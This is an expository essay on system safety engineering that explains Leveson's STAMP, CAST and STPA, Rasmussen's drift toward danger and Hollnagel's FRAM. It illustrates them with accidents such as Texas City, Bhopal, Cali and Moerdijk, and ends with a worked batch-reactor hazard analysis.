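The airline's managers were controllers too, and the process they controlled was the way their pilots flew. STAMP describes organisations as hierarchies of such control loops. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), Leveson describes the loop in management terms. A manager's responsibility is the constraint they must enforce, their authority is the set of control actions available to them, and their accountability depends at least partly on feedback.

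The whole stack is the safety control structure. Leveson's general version, based on regulated American industries such as air transport, looks like this for a system in operation:

| Controller | What it passes down | What comes back up |
|---|---|---|
| Legislature | Laws, and the funding of agencies | Government reports, hearings, lobbying, accidents |
| Regulators, courts, insurers, industry bodies and unions | Regulations, standards, certification, legal penalties | Incident and maintenance reports, notices of changes, whistleblowers' complaints |
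| Company management | Safety policy, standards, resources | Operations reports |
| Operations management | Work instructions | Problem reports, audits, requests for changes |
| Operators and automatic controllers | Commands to the machinery | Sensor readings |

Development has a similar hierarchy, from the legislature down to the engineers who design and build the system. The two hierarchies need to communicate. For example, an aircraft manufacturer has to tell airlines what its safety analysis assumed about how they would fly and maintain the aircraft, and airlines have to tell the manufacturer what goes wrong in service.

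Each level turns a broad constraint into narrower ones for the level below. Leveson analysed Ontario's public water system after *E. coli* contaminated a small town's supply. One constraint on that system was that nothing must compromise water quality. The provincial government had to set up regulators, fund them and check their work. The local utilities had to add enough chlorine and measure how much remained in the water. Measuring the chlorine gives quick feedback about possible contamination, while laboratory samples give more accurate feedback later, so a utility needs both.

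Delays tend to be longer near the top of the hierarchy. A new standard can take years to write, by which time the technology may have changed. Leveson notes that organisations often respond by leaving more decisions to the people closest to the process. Her model requires somebody suitable to be responsible for each constraint, but she does not insist on government regulation. She would prefer companies to take most of the responsibility, since they directly control the design and operation of their systems.

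### Missing feedback at Texas City

On 23 March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured more than 170. Leveson later served on the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), which examined the company's safety management.

Operators were starting up a unit and filling a tower with liquid hydrocarbons. The CSB, the federal board that investigates chemical accidents, found that at 1:04 p.m. the liquid stood 158 feet high while the control system showed 7.9 feet. The operator's screen showed how much product was leaving the unit but not how much liquid was going in. The tower overfilled, and hydrocarbons escaped through a vent stack and exploded.

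Some of this was ordinary component failure. Several instruments malfunctioned that day, and the float inside one high-level alarm was corroded and had a hole in it. But Leveson attributes most of these failures to poor maintenance, which managers were supposed to control.

The managers also relied on a misleading measurement, the injury rate. CBS News reported the panel's finding that BP had reduced personal injuries and mistaken this for evidence that its processes were safe. Injury rates mostly reflect common accidents such as falls, so a refinery can lower them even as its alarms and relief systems deteriorate.

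The regulator used a similar measure. According to EHS Today's *CSB* (2007), a trade magazine account, the board criticised OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency, for concentrating its inspections on sites with high injury rates and failing to enforce its own process safety standard at refineries. A low injury rate could therefore both reassure BP and make an inspection less likely. The company and the regulator were prone to missing the same hazards, even though they appear as separate safeguards on a diagram of the control structure.

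Workers might have corrected both pictures, but Leveson notes that every assessment of the refinery's culture found that staff were discouraged from reporting safety problems upward.

Some warnings did reach managers. Company audits identified serious risks, and the CSB's report records "Texas City kills someone" as a key risk for 2005. Missing feedback therefore only partly explains the disaster. A new reporting channel would have helped with problems that workers kept to themselves, but not with warnings that managers already had and did not act on.

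### Why STAMP has no root cause

BP first looked for the people directly responsible. EHS Today's *CSB on Refinery Blast* reported that the company announced disciplinary action against supervisors and hourly workers who had run the unit, and acknowledged that it had fired several employees. The CSB interviewed 370 witnesses and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. It stated its findings in the title of its announcement, *U.S. Chemical Safety Board Concludes Organizational and Safety Deficiencies at All Levels*.

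Leveson argues that a search for the root cause ends wherever the investigator decides to stop. One of her examples is the American Airlines Boeing 757 that crashed near Cali, Colombia, in 1995. The crew asked to approach by way of a radio beacon called Rozo, and the captain typed "R" into the flight computer instead of "ROZO". The computer used "R" for Romeo, a beacon near Bogotá, so the aircraft turned toward the mountains.

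Nobody disputes these events, but Leveson lists seven explanations of how the request for Rozo led to the wrong entry and the wrong turn:

1. The captain entered the beacon without the usual check by the other pilot.
2. The pilot changed course without checking what this would do to the flight path.
3. The approach chart labelled Rozo "R", but the computer did not.
4. The computer gave no sign that the first beacon on its list was not the nearest one with that label.
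5. The airline had not warned pilots flying to South America about duplicate labels, or trained them adequately in the computer's logic.
6. The company that supplied the charts and the navigation database had not told airlines how the two differed.
7. No single worldwide standard governed such databases.

Leveson's claim that each of these fully explains the sequence of events seems too strong, since the lack of a worldwide standard did not by itself make anyone type "R". She needs only the weaker claim that changing any one of them might well have prevented the crash. This is the ordinary test for a cause, and it does not single out one of the seven. An investigator looking for someone to blame will tend to stop at the first or second, but preventing the next crash requires going further, because disciplining a pilot leaves the duplicate labels in place for every other crew.

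In STAMP, the seven explanations are flaws at different levels of one control structure, from the cockpit to the bodies that write international standards. Leveson accepts that such an analysis will probably be of little use in a lawsuit, because it does not assign blame to a particular person or group.

Leveson's criticism is partly aimed at a simplified picture of accident investigation. The IAC followed international guidance in listing the causes of the Moscow accident without ranking them, and the CSB's report on Texas City has a chapter on "root causes" in the plural. Some ranking is also hard to avoid, because an airline that can make only one change before next month needs to know which flaw contributed most to the risk. Leveson reports that ranking recommendations was easy once she had a complete STAMP model of an accident, but the model doesn't measure how much each flaw contributed,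 so the ranking must come from the analyst's judgement.

### How CAST questions each controller

CAST, short for Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory, is STAMP's method for investigating accidents. Investigators set out the events, the hazard and the constraints, then draw the safety control structure. They start with the physical equipment and work upward, asking what each controller was responsible for, what it did or failed to do, what feedback it had, what state it took the process to be in, and why its actions made sense at the time. Before making recommendations, they also examine how the controllers communicated and how the controls had changed over the years.

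Leveson applies this to a 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, the Netherlands. Operators were restarting a reactor after maintenance and warming it with liquid ethylbenzene. The ethylbenzene reacted with the catalyst pellets, which everyone had thought impossible, and produced gas. An automatic device then closed the gas outlet, as designed, to keep liquid out of the flare system. This trapped the gas, and the pressure rose until the reactor burst.

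- **The physical equipment** worked as designed until the reactor burst. But it had too few temperature sensors to detect the hot spots where the reaction was running away.
- **The automatic control system** was set up for normal production and gave little or no help during a restart. It did not stop the process when the temperature and pressure became unsafe.
- **The operators** added heat when the reactor was already too hot. They thought it was starting too slowly, and nobody had given them a display of how fast the temperature was rising. They ignored the alarms because they expected alarms during a restart, and they had no training in starting up the plant.
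- **Management** had let operators write the start-up instructions without the necessary experience, and no safety expert reviewed them. The catalyst's composition had changed since the original tests showed that it did not react with ethylbenzene, but nobody had repeated the tests. Similar incidents had already occurred at other Shell plants.
- **The regulators** visited once a year, checked that the company had the right procedures on paper, and made a few spot checks of whether anyone followed them.

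An investigation that examined only the operators would have found several errors and could have recommended more training. Examining every controller leads to further remedies, such as more sensors, a display of the heating rate, and a new test whenever the catalyst changes.

Using CAST also reveals questions that an investigation has left unanswered. Leveson worked from the official Dutch report, so she could not ask the designers why they had left out an emergency stop, or ask the plant's hazard analysts whether they had heard about the earlier incidents. She lists these as open questions, which someone using CAST during the original investigation could have put to the people involved.

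### Whether "inadequate control" explains anything

A sceptic may suspect that "inadequate control" fits every accident. Leveson and Thomas interpret control so broadly that it includes spare parts, maintenance, insurance, law, culture and self-interest, and they write that the model omits no causes. If a meteorite hit a refinery, an analyst could blame inadequate control over the refinery's location. Every accident involves a constraint that did not hold, so an analyst can always add that something should have enforced it.

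Leveson (2004), in *Model-Based Analysis of Socio-Technical Risk*, made a similar complaint about the Management Oversight and Risk Tree (MORT), a 1970s checklist of hundreds of questions for accident investigators, such as whether supervisors had enough training. She observed that people can use MORT only because its questions are so general, and that this generality limits its value, especially for hazard analysis. STAMP should also be judged by whether its generality limits its value.

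One defence is that a framework can be useful without making predictions. Double-entry bookkeeping can record the affairs of any company, sound or bankrupt, but it still helps accountants find missing money because the two sides have to balance. Similarly, if nobody can say what feedback a manager received, the gap in the control-loop diagram can show an investigator what to ask about. Leveson proposed STAMP on the hypothesis that systems theory is a useful way to analyse accidents. That hypothesis is about the results of such analysis, so the fact that every accident fits the framework is not evidence for it.

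An analysis can explain a particular accident only if it rules something out. The surest way to achieve this is to write the analysis before the accident. Engineers can list the constraints, say who enforces each one and how, and predict that the hazard will not occur while all of them hold. An accident in which they all held would then prove the analysis wrong. Leveson's rule for the reactor's two valves is specific enough to test in this way, and it fails because the reactor could overheat with both valves open. Nobody could have refuted the statement that the reactor needed adequate control, but the programmers could not have worked out from it what to write.

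Evidence could also refute some of Leveson's general claims. She believes that a mismatch between process and process model is the most common source of interaction accidents. She would be wrong if independent reviewers classified a large sample of such accidents and found that, in most of them, the controllers had understood the situation correctly but had no means of acting on it. Leplat's finding about steelworks could also have been different, since the incidents might have been spread evenly across the work areas.

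Studying accidents alone cannot show which flaws are dangerous, because plants that have never had an accident may have the same flaws. Suppose, with invented numbers, that investigators find discouraged reporting at 90 percent of plants that have exploded. If they would find it at 90 percent of the others too, it says nothing about which plant will explode next. If they would find it at only 30 percent of the others, then discovering it at a plant multiplies the odds that the plant belongs to the first group by

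$$\frac{P(\text{flaw} \mid \text{explosion})}{P(\text{flaw} \mid \text{no explosion})} = \frac{0.9}{0.3} = 3$$

An accident investigation can help with the numerator of this fraction, but finding the denominator requires inspecting plants that have not exploded. The panel found that BP had misread injury rates across its five US refineries. This may have made a disaster more likely at all five, but it cannot explain why the explosion happened at Texas City rather than at another refinery. To explain that, an investigator would have to compare the five refineries' control structures and find something that Texas City lacked and the others had.

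## How safe systems become unsafe over time

A diagram of a safety control structure shows the system at one moment, but the plant, its staff and its rules keep changing. Leveson based STAMP partly on the work of Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer who wanted to know why protections that were good enough at first tend to decay, and why the people who depend on them seldom notice.

### Pressure toward the boundary

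Instructions never settle everything about a job, so people still have to choose when to do a task and what to do when two tasks clash. Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, points out that civil servants can strike without walking out, just by following all their rules. Even nuclear plant operators regularly modify their instructions, which he considers quite rational given their workload and available time.

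People use that freedom to try small variations in how they work. Rasmussen compares these variations to the random movements of molecules in a gas. They would have no overall direction by themselves, but workers tend to keep the ones that save effort, and managers encourage the ones that save money. He pictures work as moving within a space bounded by the points at which the firm goes bankrupt, the staff have more work than they will accept, and the work becomes unsafe. Moving away from the first two boundaries tends to bring work closer to the third. A firm can see losses in its accounts, and workers know when they are tired, but a crew may get no signal that it is close to an accident. Safety campaigns counter this movement toward danger, but only while people keep them up.

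Extra layers of protection can hide the movement, because removing one layer has no visible effect while the others hold. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a plant has one leak a year and three independent safeguards, each of which fails to contain a leak with probability 0.01. The expected number of disasters per year is

$$0.01 \times 0.01 \times 0.01 = 0.000001$$

or one in a million years. A manager who switches off one safeguard to save money raises this to one in 10,000 years, which may look like a fair price. But if three managers in three departments each switch off one safeguard, and each assumes that the other two are running, the plant has a disaster every year. Each manager did the sum correctly and was wrong about what the others were doing.

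Rasmussen found this pattern in the loss of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized outside Zeebrugge in 1987. He traced the accident to decisions about the ship's design, its cargo and passenger numbers, the berths at two ports, the timetable and the crew's working patterns. Some of these decisions reduced the ship's stability and others changed the docking routine. The people who made them worked in different departments and were each trying to run their own part of the business cheaply, so none could easily see how the decisions combined.

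A wider safety margin may not help for long, since people can adapt to it. Rasmussen gives the examples of radar on ships and anti-lock brakes on cars, which users may respond to by travelling faster or closer to others. He prefers to identify the boundary of safe operation, make it visible to the people working near it, and let them practise recovering from mistakes there.

### Bhopal

On the night of 2 December 1984, methyl isocyanate (MIC), a toxic chemical used to make pesticide, escaped from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. The plant had begun making MIC only in 1980. It stood less than two kilometres from the city's railway station, with shantytowns along its edge, according to the French Ministry for Sustainable Development (2014).

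MIC reacts with water and gives off heat. Refrigeration was supposed to keep the stored liquid at about 0°C, so that any reaction would be slow. If gas did form, vent lines described by AIChE, the American chemical engineers' institute, led from each tank to a scrubber, which would neutralise the gas, and to a flare tower, which would burn it. The plant lost all three protections within about six months:

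1. In June 1984 the plant shut off the refrigeration, according to *The Crime of Union Carbide 07*, part of a campaigners' history of the disaster.
2. On 22 October the Indian subsidiary stopped making MIC because it had enough in store. One tank, number 610, held 41 tonnes, and another held 43.
3. On 23 October the plant put the scrubber on standby. *The Crime of Union Carbide 03* quotes this from Union Carbide's own report, which also gives the temperature in Tank 610 before the accident as 15 to 20°C.
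4. By December the flare tower was out of service as well, for maintenance on corroded pipes.

Then water got into the tank. *The Use and Storage of Methyl Isocyanate (MIC) at Bayer CropScience* (US National Academies, 2012) describes how the temperature and pressure rose rapidly and the MIC began to react with itself, which produced more heat. Shortly after midnight a safety valve opened. The gas passed through the idle scrubber, and there was no working flare to burn it.

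Leveson adds that Union Carbide and its subsidiary, under financial and political pressure, had put off maintenance, cut the workforce and changed how workers replaced each other on shifts. In her account, a series of separate decisions brought the plant to the point where a slight error could cause a catastrophe, though nobody had decided to make it dangerous.

This description fits some of the decisions better than others. Putting the scrubber on standby the day after production stopped makes sense to someone who thinks of it as production equipment, but that person has forgotten the 84 tonnes still in the tanks. Repairing corroded pipes is ordinary good practice. The refrigeration decision is harder to excuse, because anyone who compared the tank's temperature with the required one could see the violation without knowing anything about other departments.

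People still disagree about how the water got into the tank at Bhopal. Leveson says that a maintenance worker washed out some pipes without inserting a slip disk, a plate that would have kept the water from going further. Union Carbide has long maintained that somebody put the water in deliberately. The answer matters less to Rasmussen's argument than it would in court, because he holds that if one trigger had not caused such an accident, another would have done so later. A similar leak the year before, with much milder consequences, gives this some support. But his claim is too strong for Bhopal, because the company meant to turn the stored MIC into pesticide. Another trigger would have had to come while the tanks still held plenty of MIC and the safeguards were down.

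Rasmussen also cites court reports on Flixborough, a British chemical plant that exploded in 1974, and on Chernobyl. All of his cases ended in disaster, so we cannot tell from them how many firms drift in the same way but never have an accident, or notice the drift and reverse it.

### When one part changes and its controls do not

A system can also become unsafe without anyone taking shortcuts. Leveson uses Jacques Leplat's term "asynchronous evolution" for cases where one part of a system changes and the parts designed around it stay the same. The Ariane 5 rocket flew a different trajectory from its predecessor, Ariane 4, but kept the earlier rocket's inertial reference software. Engineers designed the procedures for heart pacemakers assuming the patient would be an adult who lay quietly while a doctor programmed the device, but doctors later began implanting pacemakers in children.

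Leveson's 2026 paper on healthcare, *Safety-III*, describes a more ordinary case. A nurse did not give a patient a drug before an operation. She had never given it before similar operations, and no harm had resulted, but this procedure was new to the hospital and nobody had told her that the patient needed the drug. The doctor did not mention it when handing over the patient, because that had never been necessary, and the electronic record did not specify who should give it. Everyone involved thought someone else had taken care of it. The drug was missed three times before investigators examined the whole system.

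Rasmussen describes people moving toward a boundary, but here the boundary moved while the nurse kept working exactly as before. Watching for corner-cutting would not have caught the problem, but a rule requiring someone to review the handover whenever the hospital adopts a new procedure might have. A company that replaces one AI model with another inside an otherwise unchanged product would need a similar rule.

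Slow rule-making makes such mismatches last longer. Rasmussen cites an estimate that American regulators typically need 6 to 10 years to develop adequate detailed rules. Leveson wrote in 2004 that new technologies reached the market in two or three years and might be obsolete in five. On those figures, if regulators began writing a rule on the day a product appeared, they could finish it one to five years after the product became obsolete. Rasmussen and Svedung (2000) conclude in *Proactive Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* that managing risk by responding to past accidents no longer works when hazards change this often.

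One response is to write rules broad enough that they do not go out of date. The "general duty clause" in American law requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious harm, and leaves the details to them. Safety then depends on whether the company understands its own hazards, and Rasmussen notes public concern that such rules are loose and hard to enforce. Regulators have therefore tended to also require documents showing how the company complies.

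### FRAM: tracing how ordinary variation combines

Erik Hollnagel, another safety researcher, developed a method for studying the everyday adjustments that Rasmussen described. He calls it the Functional Resonance Analysis Method, or FRAM. In Hollnagel (2018), in *The Functional Resonance Analysis Method*, a short handbook, the analyst begins with the functions that an activity requires, meaning things that people, organisations or machines have to do, and describes each by up to six aspects. The handbook's teaching example is a cup of instant noodles:

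| Aspect | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Input | What starts the function, or what the function transforms | Boiling water covers the noodles, so the wait begins |
| Output | The result | Tender noodles |
| Precondition | What must be true before the function can start | The lid is half open before anyone pours |
| Resource | What the function needs or uses up | A clock to time the wait |
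| Control | What guides or regulates the function | The filling instructions |
| Time | When the function happens, or for how long | Two to three minutes |

Functions connect when the output of one is an aspect of another, and the analyst must include a function that supplies each aspect. If "two to three minutes" is listed as the time for the wait, the analyst has to add "read the instructions" as the function that supplies it. This rule could have exposed the problem with the nurse, but only if the analyst had thought of the drug. An analyst who listed "told to give the drug" as an input would have found no function that produced it.

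Next the analyst asks how each function's output normally varies. It may come too early, on time, too late or never, and it may be precise, acceptable or imprecise. Hollnagel starts by assuming that machines vary little, people vary often and widely, and organisations vary slowly but widely. The analyst then traces the variation from one function to the next.

ICAO's *FRAM* (2024), guidance from the UN's aviation agency, gives the example of someone making coffee who puts the filter in slightly crooked. The output of that step, "filter in place", is a precondition for adding the coffee, and it is now imprecise. The person adds the coffee anyway, and at a later step the filter and the coffee fall down. Usually this does not happen, because people look at the filter again and straighten it.

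Suppose that coffee spills only when the filter is crooked, the person doesn't check it and they pour in a hurry, and that each of these happens on one morning in ten. None of these would count as a failure by itself. If they are independent, all three coincide on one morning in a thousand. But if they all happen exactly when the person is late for work, the coffee spills on one morning in ten. Hollnagel calls this "functional" resonance, as distinct from random resonance, because people adjust to the same conditions in fairly regular ways, so their adjustments can coincide.

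He also calls such outcomes "non-causal", which goes too far, because the crooked filter, the missing glance and the fast pour caused the spill together. The example does support the claim that none of them was enough alone, but this is emergence only in the modest sense.

ICAO warns that FRAM takes a lot of time and needs detailed information about the system, and considers it better suited to systems already in operation than to those still being designed. The standard method gives no probabilities, although newer extensions do. Its assumption that machines vary little is only a default, and Hollnagel himself says that software can be so complicated that nobody really knows how it works.

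### Safety-II against Safety-III

Hollnagel defines safety, in his wider Safety-II programme, as a condition in which as much as possible goes well. He contrasts this with Safety-I, his name for the conventional aim of having as little as possible go wrong. Leveson answered with Safety-III, her name for the systems approach that includes STAMP.

Hollnagel's best argument is that successes and accidents come from the same behaviour. Instructions never quite match the work, so people adjust what they do, and nearly always the adjustment is why the work gets done. Occasionally a similar adjustment contributes to an accident. An investigator who then forbids it may be banning something staff rely on every day. Hollnagel therefore wants investigators to learn how an activity normally succeeds before they ask why it failed.

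Leveson calls Safety-I a straw man because safety engineers have spent at least 70 years trying to prevent accidents in advance. She also finds "going well" too vague to guide anyone. She points out in her 2026 paper that successes and failures can increase together, as when a chemical plant meets its quotas but leaks toxins.

Her most convincing argument is about what people can learn from success. The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, treated patients hundreds of times before it gave one a massive overdose. Suppose that skipping a certain check harms one patient in a hundred. The chance that a nurse can skip it a hundred times without harming anyone is

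$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$$

More than a third of nurses who tried this would have a perfect record and would think they had good reason to carry on. Leveson describes something similar in outpatient surgery. Hospitals have moved more complicated operations into outpatient units to save money, and have added staffing ratios, checklists and pauses before the operation to make up for the extra risk. Doctors and nurses often waive these safeguards to keep up with the number of patients, which is an example of both adaptation and Rasmussen's migration.

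She does not want to abolish adaptation. Drawing on Rasmussen's earlier work, she lists what a design must give people before they can adapt safely: a sign that something is wrong, accurate information in time to use it, and a way to intervene. At Fukushima in 2011, the tsunami flooded electrical equipment in the basement, and the operators, though highly trained, lost their instruments and much of their ability to act.

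Hollnagel is more convincing than Leveson on whether accident investigators should study how things usually go right. Leveson sees no reason to spend time on this, because "we know that before the accident occurred". But her own case of the nurse suggests that investigators do not always know. To explain the missing drug, they had to find out that the nurse normally did not give it and that this had always been harmless. Studying ordinary work also provides a comparison that accident reports lack, since they cover only accidents. If staff skip a check on every shift, skipping it cannot be what made the day of the accident different, though it may still be dangerous.

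The two approaches are closer in practice than their published arguments suggest. In a 2014 book that Leveson quotes, Hollnagel wrote that constraining variation cannot prevent bad outcomes because it would also affect good ones. Leveson replies that locked cockpit doors are worth having because they keep attackers out, even though a Germanwings co-pilot used one to shut out his captain and crash the aircraft. But the last step of FRAM, as described in Hollnagel's handbook, includes damping the variation that can lead to harm. Leveson also observes that he ends the 2014 book by recommending that established practices continue alongside the study of what goes well. ICAO treats the approaches as complementary.

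Hollnagel and Leveson still differ over who should judge which adaptations are safe. Hollnagel starts with the people who do the work, because they know how it is really done. Leveson thinks it wrong to hold nurses and technicians responsible for anticipating rare accidents, and gives that job to specialists who work with them. The example of the outpatient units supports Leveson, because staff under pressure to treat more patients are badly placed to judge which checks they can drop. She also cites aviation's excellent safety record, which is weaker evidence. Airlines and regulators changed aircraft, training, traffic control and incident reporting over the same decades, so we cannot tell from the record which theory deserves the credit.

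### Measuring the movement before an accident

A leading indicator is a measurement that gives warning before an accident. Rasmussen suggests looking for good ones in the assumptions that every safety analysis makes about how people will run and maintain the plant. Once the plant is operating, its managers can check whether those assumptions still hold and update the analysis. At Bhopal, a daily count of how many of the three protections were working would have fallen from three to none between June and December.

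A bad indicator can be worse than none, as BP's reliance on injury rates at Texas City showed. Leveson describes agencies that rewarded the groups with the fewest reported incidents. People hid smaller incidents, so nobody investigated them, and serious accidents increased even as reports fell. She proposes rewarding groups for reporting incidents instead.

To show that an indicator works, researchers would have to record it at many sites before anyone knew the outcome, decide in advance what counts as a warning, and compare accident rates at sites with and without a warning. This is hard because disasters are rare. If an industry has 100 plants and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a major accident per year, the industry averages one every ten years, and collecting 20 would take about two centuries. Researchers can use leaks and near misses as the outcome instead, but only by assuming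 that these have the same causes as disasters, and that assumption failed for injuries.

Neither Rasmussen nor Leveson offers a test of this kind. Rasmussen argues from accidents that had already happened. Leveson reports that collecting data during operation has played an important part in making aviation and nuclear power safer. Her testimony is informed, but it does not establish that any particular measurement predicted an accident. The case for leading indicators therefore rests mostly on a good argument and suggestive examples.

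An indicator also needs a known safety limit to measure against. Rasmussen thought that analysts could state these limits in advance for well-understood, tightly coupled plants such as power stations, but that doing so for looser kinds of work was still a research problem. Leveson is more pessimistic and says that people usually discover such limits by crossing them. The staff at Bhopal could have checked the tank's temperature against the required one on any day. The hospital staff had no limit to check against because nobody had yet recognised the missing drug as a hazard.

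## STPA worked through step by step

STPA, short for System-Theoretic Process Analysis, is Leveson's procedure for finding a system's safety limits before an accident happens. It is based on STAMP and has four steps. The analyst first defines the losses, hazards and constraints, then draws the control structure, then looks for control actions that could cause a hazard, and finally works out how each hazard could come about.

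The batch reactor that overheated when its computer froze the controls is a convenient example because the analyst can start with just two valves. John Thomas, a former doctoral student of Leveson's who wrote the handbook's chapter on the method, uses this reactor in his *STAMP/STPA Intermediate Tutorial* to teach the first three steps and the beginning of the fourth.

### Step 1: losses, hazards and constraints

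Thomas lists two losses: people die from exposure to a toxic chemical, and the company loses money. His two hazards are that the plant releases the chemical and that it cannot make its product. STPA counts a halt in production as a hazard because it leads to a loss that the company cares about, though few people would call it one.

"The plant releases a toxic chemical" is too broad for a programmer to work from. *Applying Systems Thinking to System Safety Requirements*, another set of slides about the reactor, gives a narrower hazard, in which catalyst is in the reactor while no water is flowing through the condenser. This is easier to program against, but it covers only releases caused by overheating. A corroded tank could leak the chemical even while the cooling worked. Leveson and Thomas warn that analysts who mention components at this stage can easily overlook other causes. They advise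 starting with no more than seven to ten broad hazards and dividing them later, so the missing cooling water belongs under the toxic release as a sub-hazard.

The analyst then turns each hazard into a constraint by reversing it. The plant must not release toxic chemicals, and the reactor must not contain catalyst without enough cooling water. Another constraint is that if the plant does release the chemical, somebody or something must detect the release and limit the harm. None of these constraints specifies a device. Leveson and Thomas think that requiring, say, a particular gas alarm at this stage could keep engineers from considering something better.

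### Step 2: the control structure

In Thomas's diagram, the operator is at the top and can tell the computer to start or stop the process. The computer can open or close the water and catalyst valves, which act on the plant.

To work out what feedback is needed, Leveson and Thomas give each controller its responsibilities and ask what it has to know to carry them out. For example, an aircraft's brake controller that must pulse the brakes during a skid has to know that the aircraft is skidding, so it needs the wheel speeds. The same reasoning gives the following for the reactor's computer:

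| Responsibility | What the process model must contain | Possible feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Cool the reactor whenever it contains catalyst | Whether it contains catalyst | Catalyst valve position, catalyst flow meter |
| Increase the cooling until it carries away the heat of the reaction | How much water is flowing, and how hot the reactor is | Water flow meter, thermometer |
| Warn the operator about faults | Which equipment is faulty | Gearbox oil sensor and similar instruments |

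The control structure shows what information each part of the system can send to the others, regardless of the wires or radios that carry it. An arrow from the computer to a valve means the computer can send the valve a command, but the valve may not carry it out. Sometimes drawing the diagram is enough to reveal a problem, such as two controllers that can send conflicting commands to the same valve. An analyst can begin with one controller, one control action and one process, so the work can start long before the design is finished.

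### Step 3: unsafe control actions

An unsafe control action is one that leads to a hazard in a particular context, assuming the worst conditions in the surroundings. It can be unsafe to withhold a command, to give it, to give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or to continue it for too long or too short a time. Thomas's table has these entries for opening the two valves:

| Command | Not given | Given | Wrong timing or order | Wrong duration |
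|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open water valve | Computer does not open the water valve when the catalyst valve is open | | Computer opens the water valve more than X seconds after the catalyst valve | Computer stops opening the water valve too soon when the catalyst valve is open |
| Open catalyst valve | | Computer opens the catalyst valve when the water valve is not open | Computer opens the catalyst valve more than X seconds before the water valve | |

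Engineers who know the reaction would have to supply the value of X. The full table also covers closing the valves.

The wrong-duration entry for the water valve closely matches the accident, in which the computer began increasing the cooling water and then stopped. An analyst could have written that entry without thinking about gearboxes or false alarms. But Thomas made his table long after the accident, so it does not show that an analyst would have written the entry beforehand.

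Which cells are empty depends on the hazards chosen in step 1. Failing to open the catalyst valve does not release anything toxic, so Thomas leaves that cell blank. But it stops production, his other hazard, so an analyst who traced commands to both hazards would fill the cell in.

Each entry has to specify the context, meaning the actual state of the plant. "The computer opens the catalyst valve, causing a release" is a bad entry because it gives the outcome but not the conditions that make the command dangerous. "The computer opens the catalyst valve when its model of the plant wrongly shows water flowing" is also a bad entry, because the error in the model is a cause, and causes belong in step 4. Analysts include an entry even if a safeguard, such as the reactor's relief valve, might prevent the loss, because the safeguard may not work.

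Leveson and Thomas call the four types "provably complete", though they do not give the proof. The idea is that a controller either gives a command or does not, and a command it gives may be wrong for the situation, or right but badly timed or of the wrong length. Commands that are too strong, too weak or in the wrong direction count as wrong for the situation. Even with a complete set of column headings, the analyst may still miss some entries.

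### Thomas's formal version

An analyst who fills in the table from memory may overlook a context. Thomas (2012), in *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*, a report for Sandia National Laboratories, addresses this by writing each unsafe control action as four separate parts:

$$(S,\ T,\ CA,\ C)$$

*S* is the controller, *T* is the type, *CA* is the control action, and *C* is the context. One entry from the reactor table becomes

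- *S*: the computer
- *T*: provided
- *CA*: open the catalyst valve
- *C*: the water valve is not open

Thomas uses only two types here, "provided" and "not provided". He handles timing by asking, for each context, whether a command would be hazardous if it came too early or too late. He handles duration by treating "stop opening the valve" as a separate command.

A context is a combination of conditions, each of which gives a value to one variable taken from the hazards. The reactor's narrower hazard involves catalyst and cooling water, so there are two yes-or-no variables and four contexts. "Enough water" means enough to carry away the heat the reaction produces once the catalyst is in.

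| Catalyst in the reactor? | Enough water flowing? | Hazardous to open the catalyst valve? | Hazardous not to open the water valve further? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Yes | No |
| No | Yes | No | No |
| Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | No | No |

A computer program can list the combinations, but engineers have to fill in the last two columns because the answers depend on the plant's chemistry and physics.

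The top row concerns how the plant normally ran. In Kletz's account, the computer had apparently opened the catalyst valve before enough water was flowing. An analyst who found this before the accident could have asked the engineers either to reverse the order or to show that a short delay was harmless.

Suppose the analyst adds a third condition, whether an instrument is reporting a fault somewhere in the plant, which brings the table to eight rows. Low oil in a gearbox does not reduce the heat the reaction produces, so the answers are the same with or without such a fault. One of the new rows describes the accident, with catalyst in the reactor, too little water, and a fault signal. Failing to open the water valve further is hazardous in that row, so the computer's instruction for handling faults was unsafe in that situation.

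Each added yes-or-no condition doubles the table, so *n* conditions give 2ⁿ rows. Ten conditions give 1,024 rows, and twenty give more than a million. Variables with more than two values make the table grow even faster. *Generating Executable Software Requirements Through Hazard Analysis*, a set of slides about a controller for train doors, lists five variables. Four of them have three possible values and the other has four, counting "unknown" as a value each time:

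$$3 \times 3 \times 3 \times 3 \times 4 = 324$$

The controller has four commands and can give or withhold each, so checking every case means answering 2,592 questions, not counting those about timing.

Thomas (2013) calls this a "brute-force" approach in his doctoral thesis, which has the same title as his Sandia report, and offers ways to shorten it. Analysts can merge rows when a condition makes no difference. They can also start with a few broad variables and divide them later. For example, for a machine that treats tumours with a proton beam, the analyst starts with the area the beam is about to hit, then breaks this down into the positions of the table and of the patient on it, and the energy, shape and path of the beam.

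Merging rows requires knowing that a condition makes no difference. It is safe to ignore a gearbox fault in the reactor table, but if "fault" also includes a broken water pump, the merged row hides a case in which opening the valve does not help.

Thomas says the program lists every combination, so the engineers only have to delete the harmless ones. This works only if the list of variables is complete, and he acknowledges in the thesis that the user still has to identify the relevant ones. At Shell's Moerdijk plant, for example, nobody suspected that the changed catalyst was dangerous. Analysts who made the same assumption would have had no reason to include the catalyst's composition as a variable, and a program could have listed millions of contexts without including the dangerous one.

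### From unsafe control actions to requirements

Analysts turn unsafe control actions into requirements by reversing them, as they did with hazards:

| Unsafe control action | Requirement |
|---|---|
| The computer opens the catalyst valve when the water valve is not open. | The computer must not open the catalyst valve when the water valve is not open. |
| The computer stops opening the water valve too soon when the catalyst valve is open. | Whenever the reactor contains catalyst, the computer must keep opening the water valve until the flow is enough to carry away the heat of the reaction. |

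The catalyst requirement is Thomas's. The cooling requirement applies the same method but changes his wording in two ways. It replaces "too soon" with a condition that engineers can turn into a number and test. It also applies whenever the reactor contains catalyst, because the reaction can continue after the catalyst valve has closed. The constraint in Thomas's tutorial, that the computer must open the water valve "whenever catalyst valve is open", would stop applying once the catalyst valve closed.

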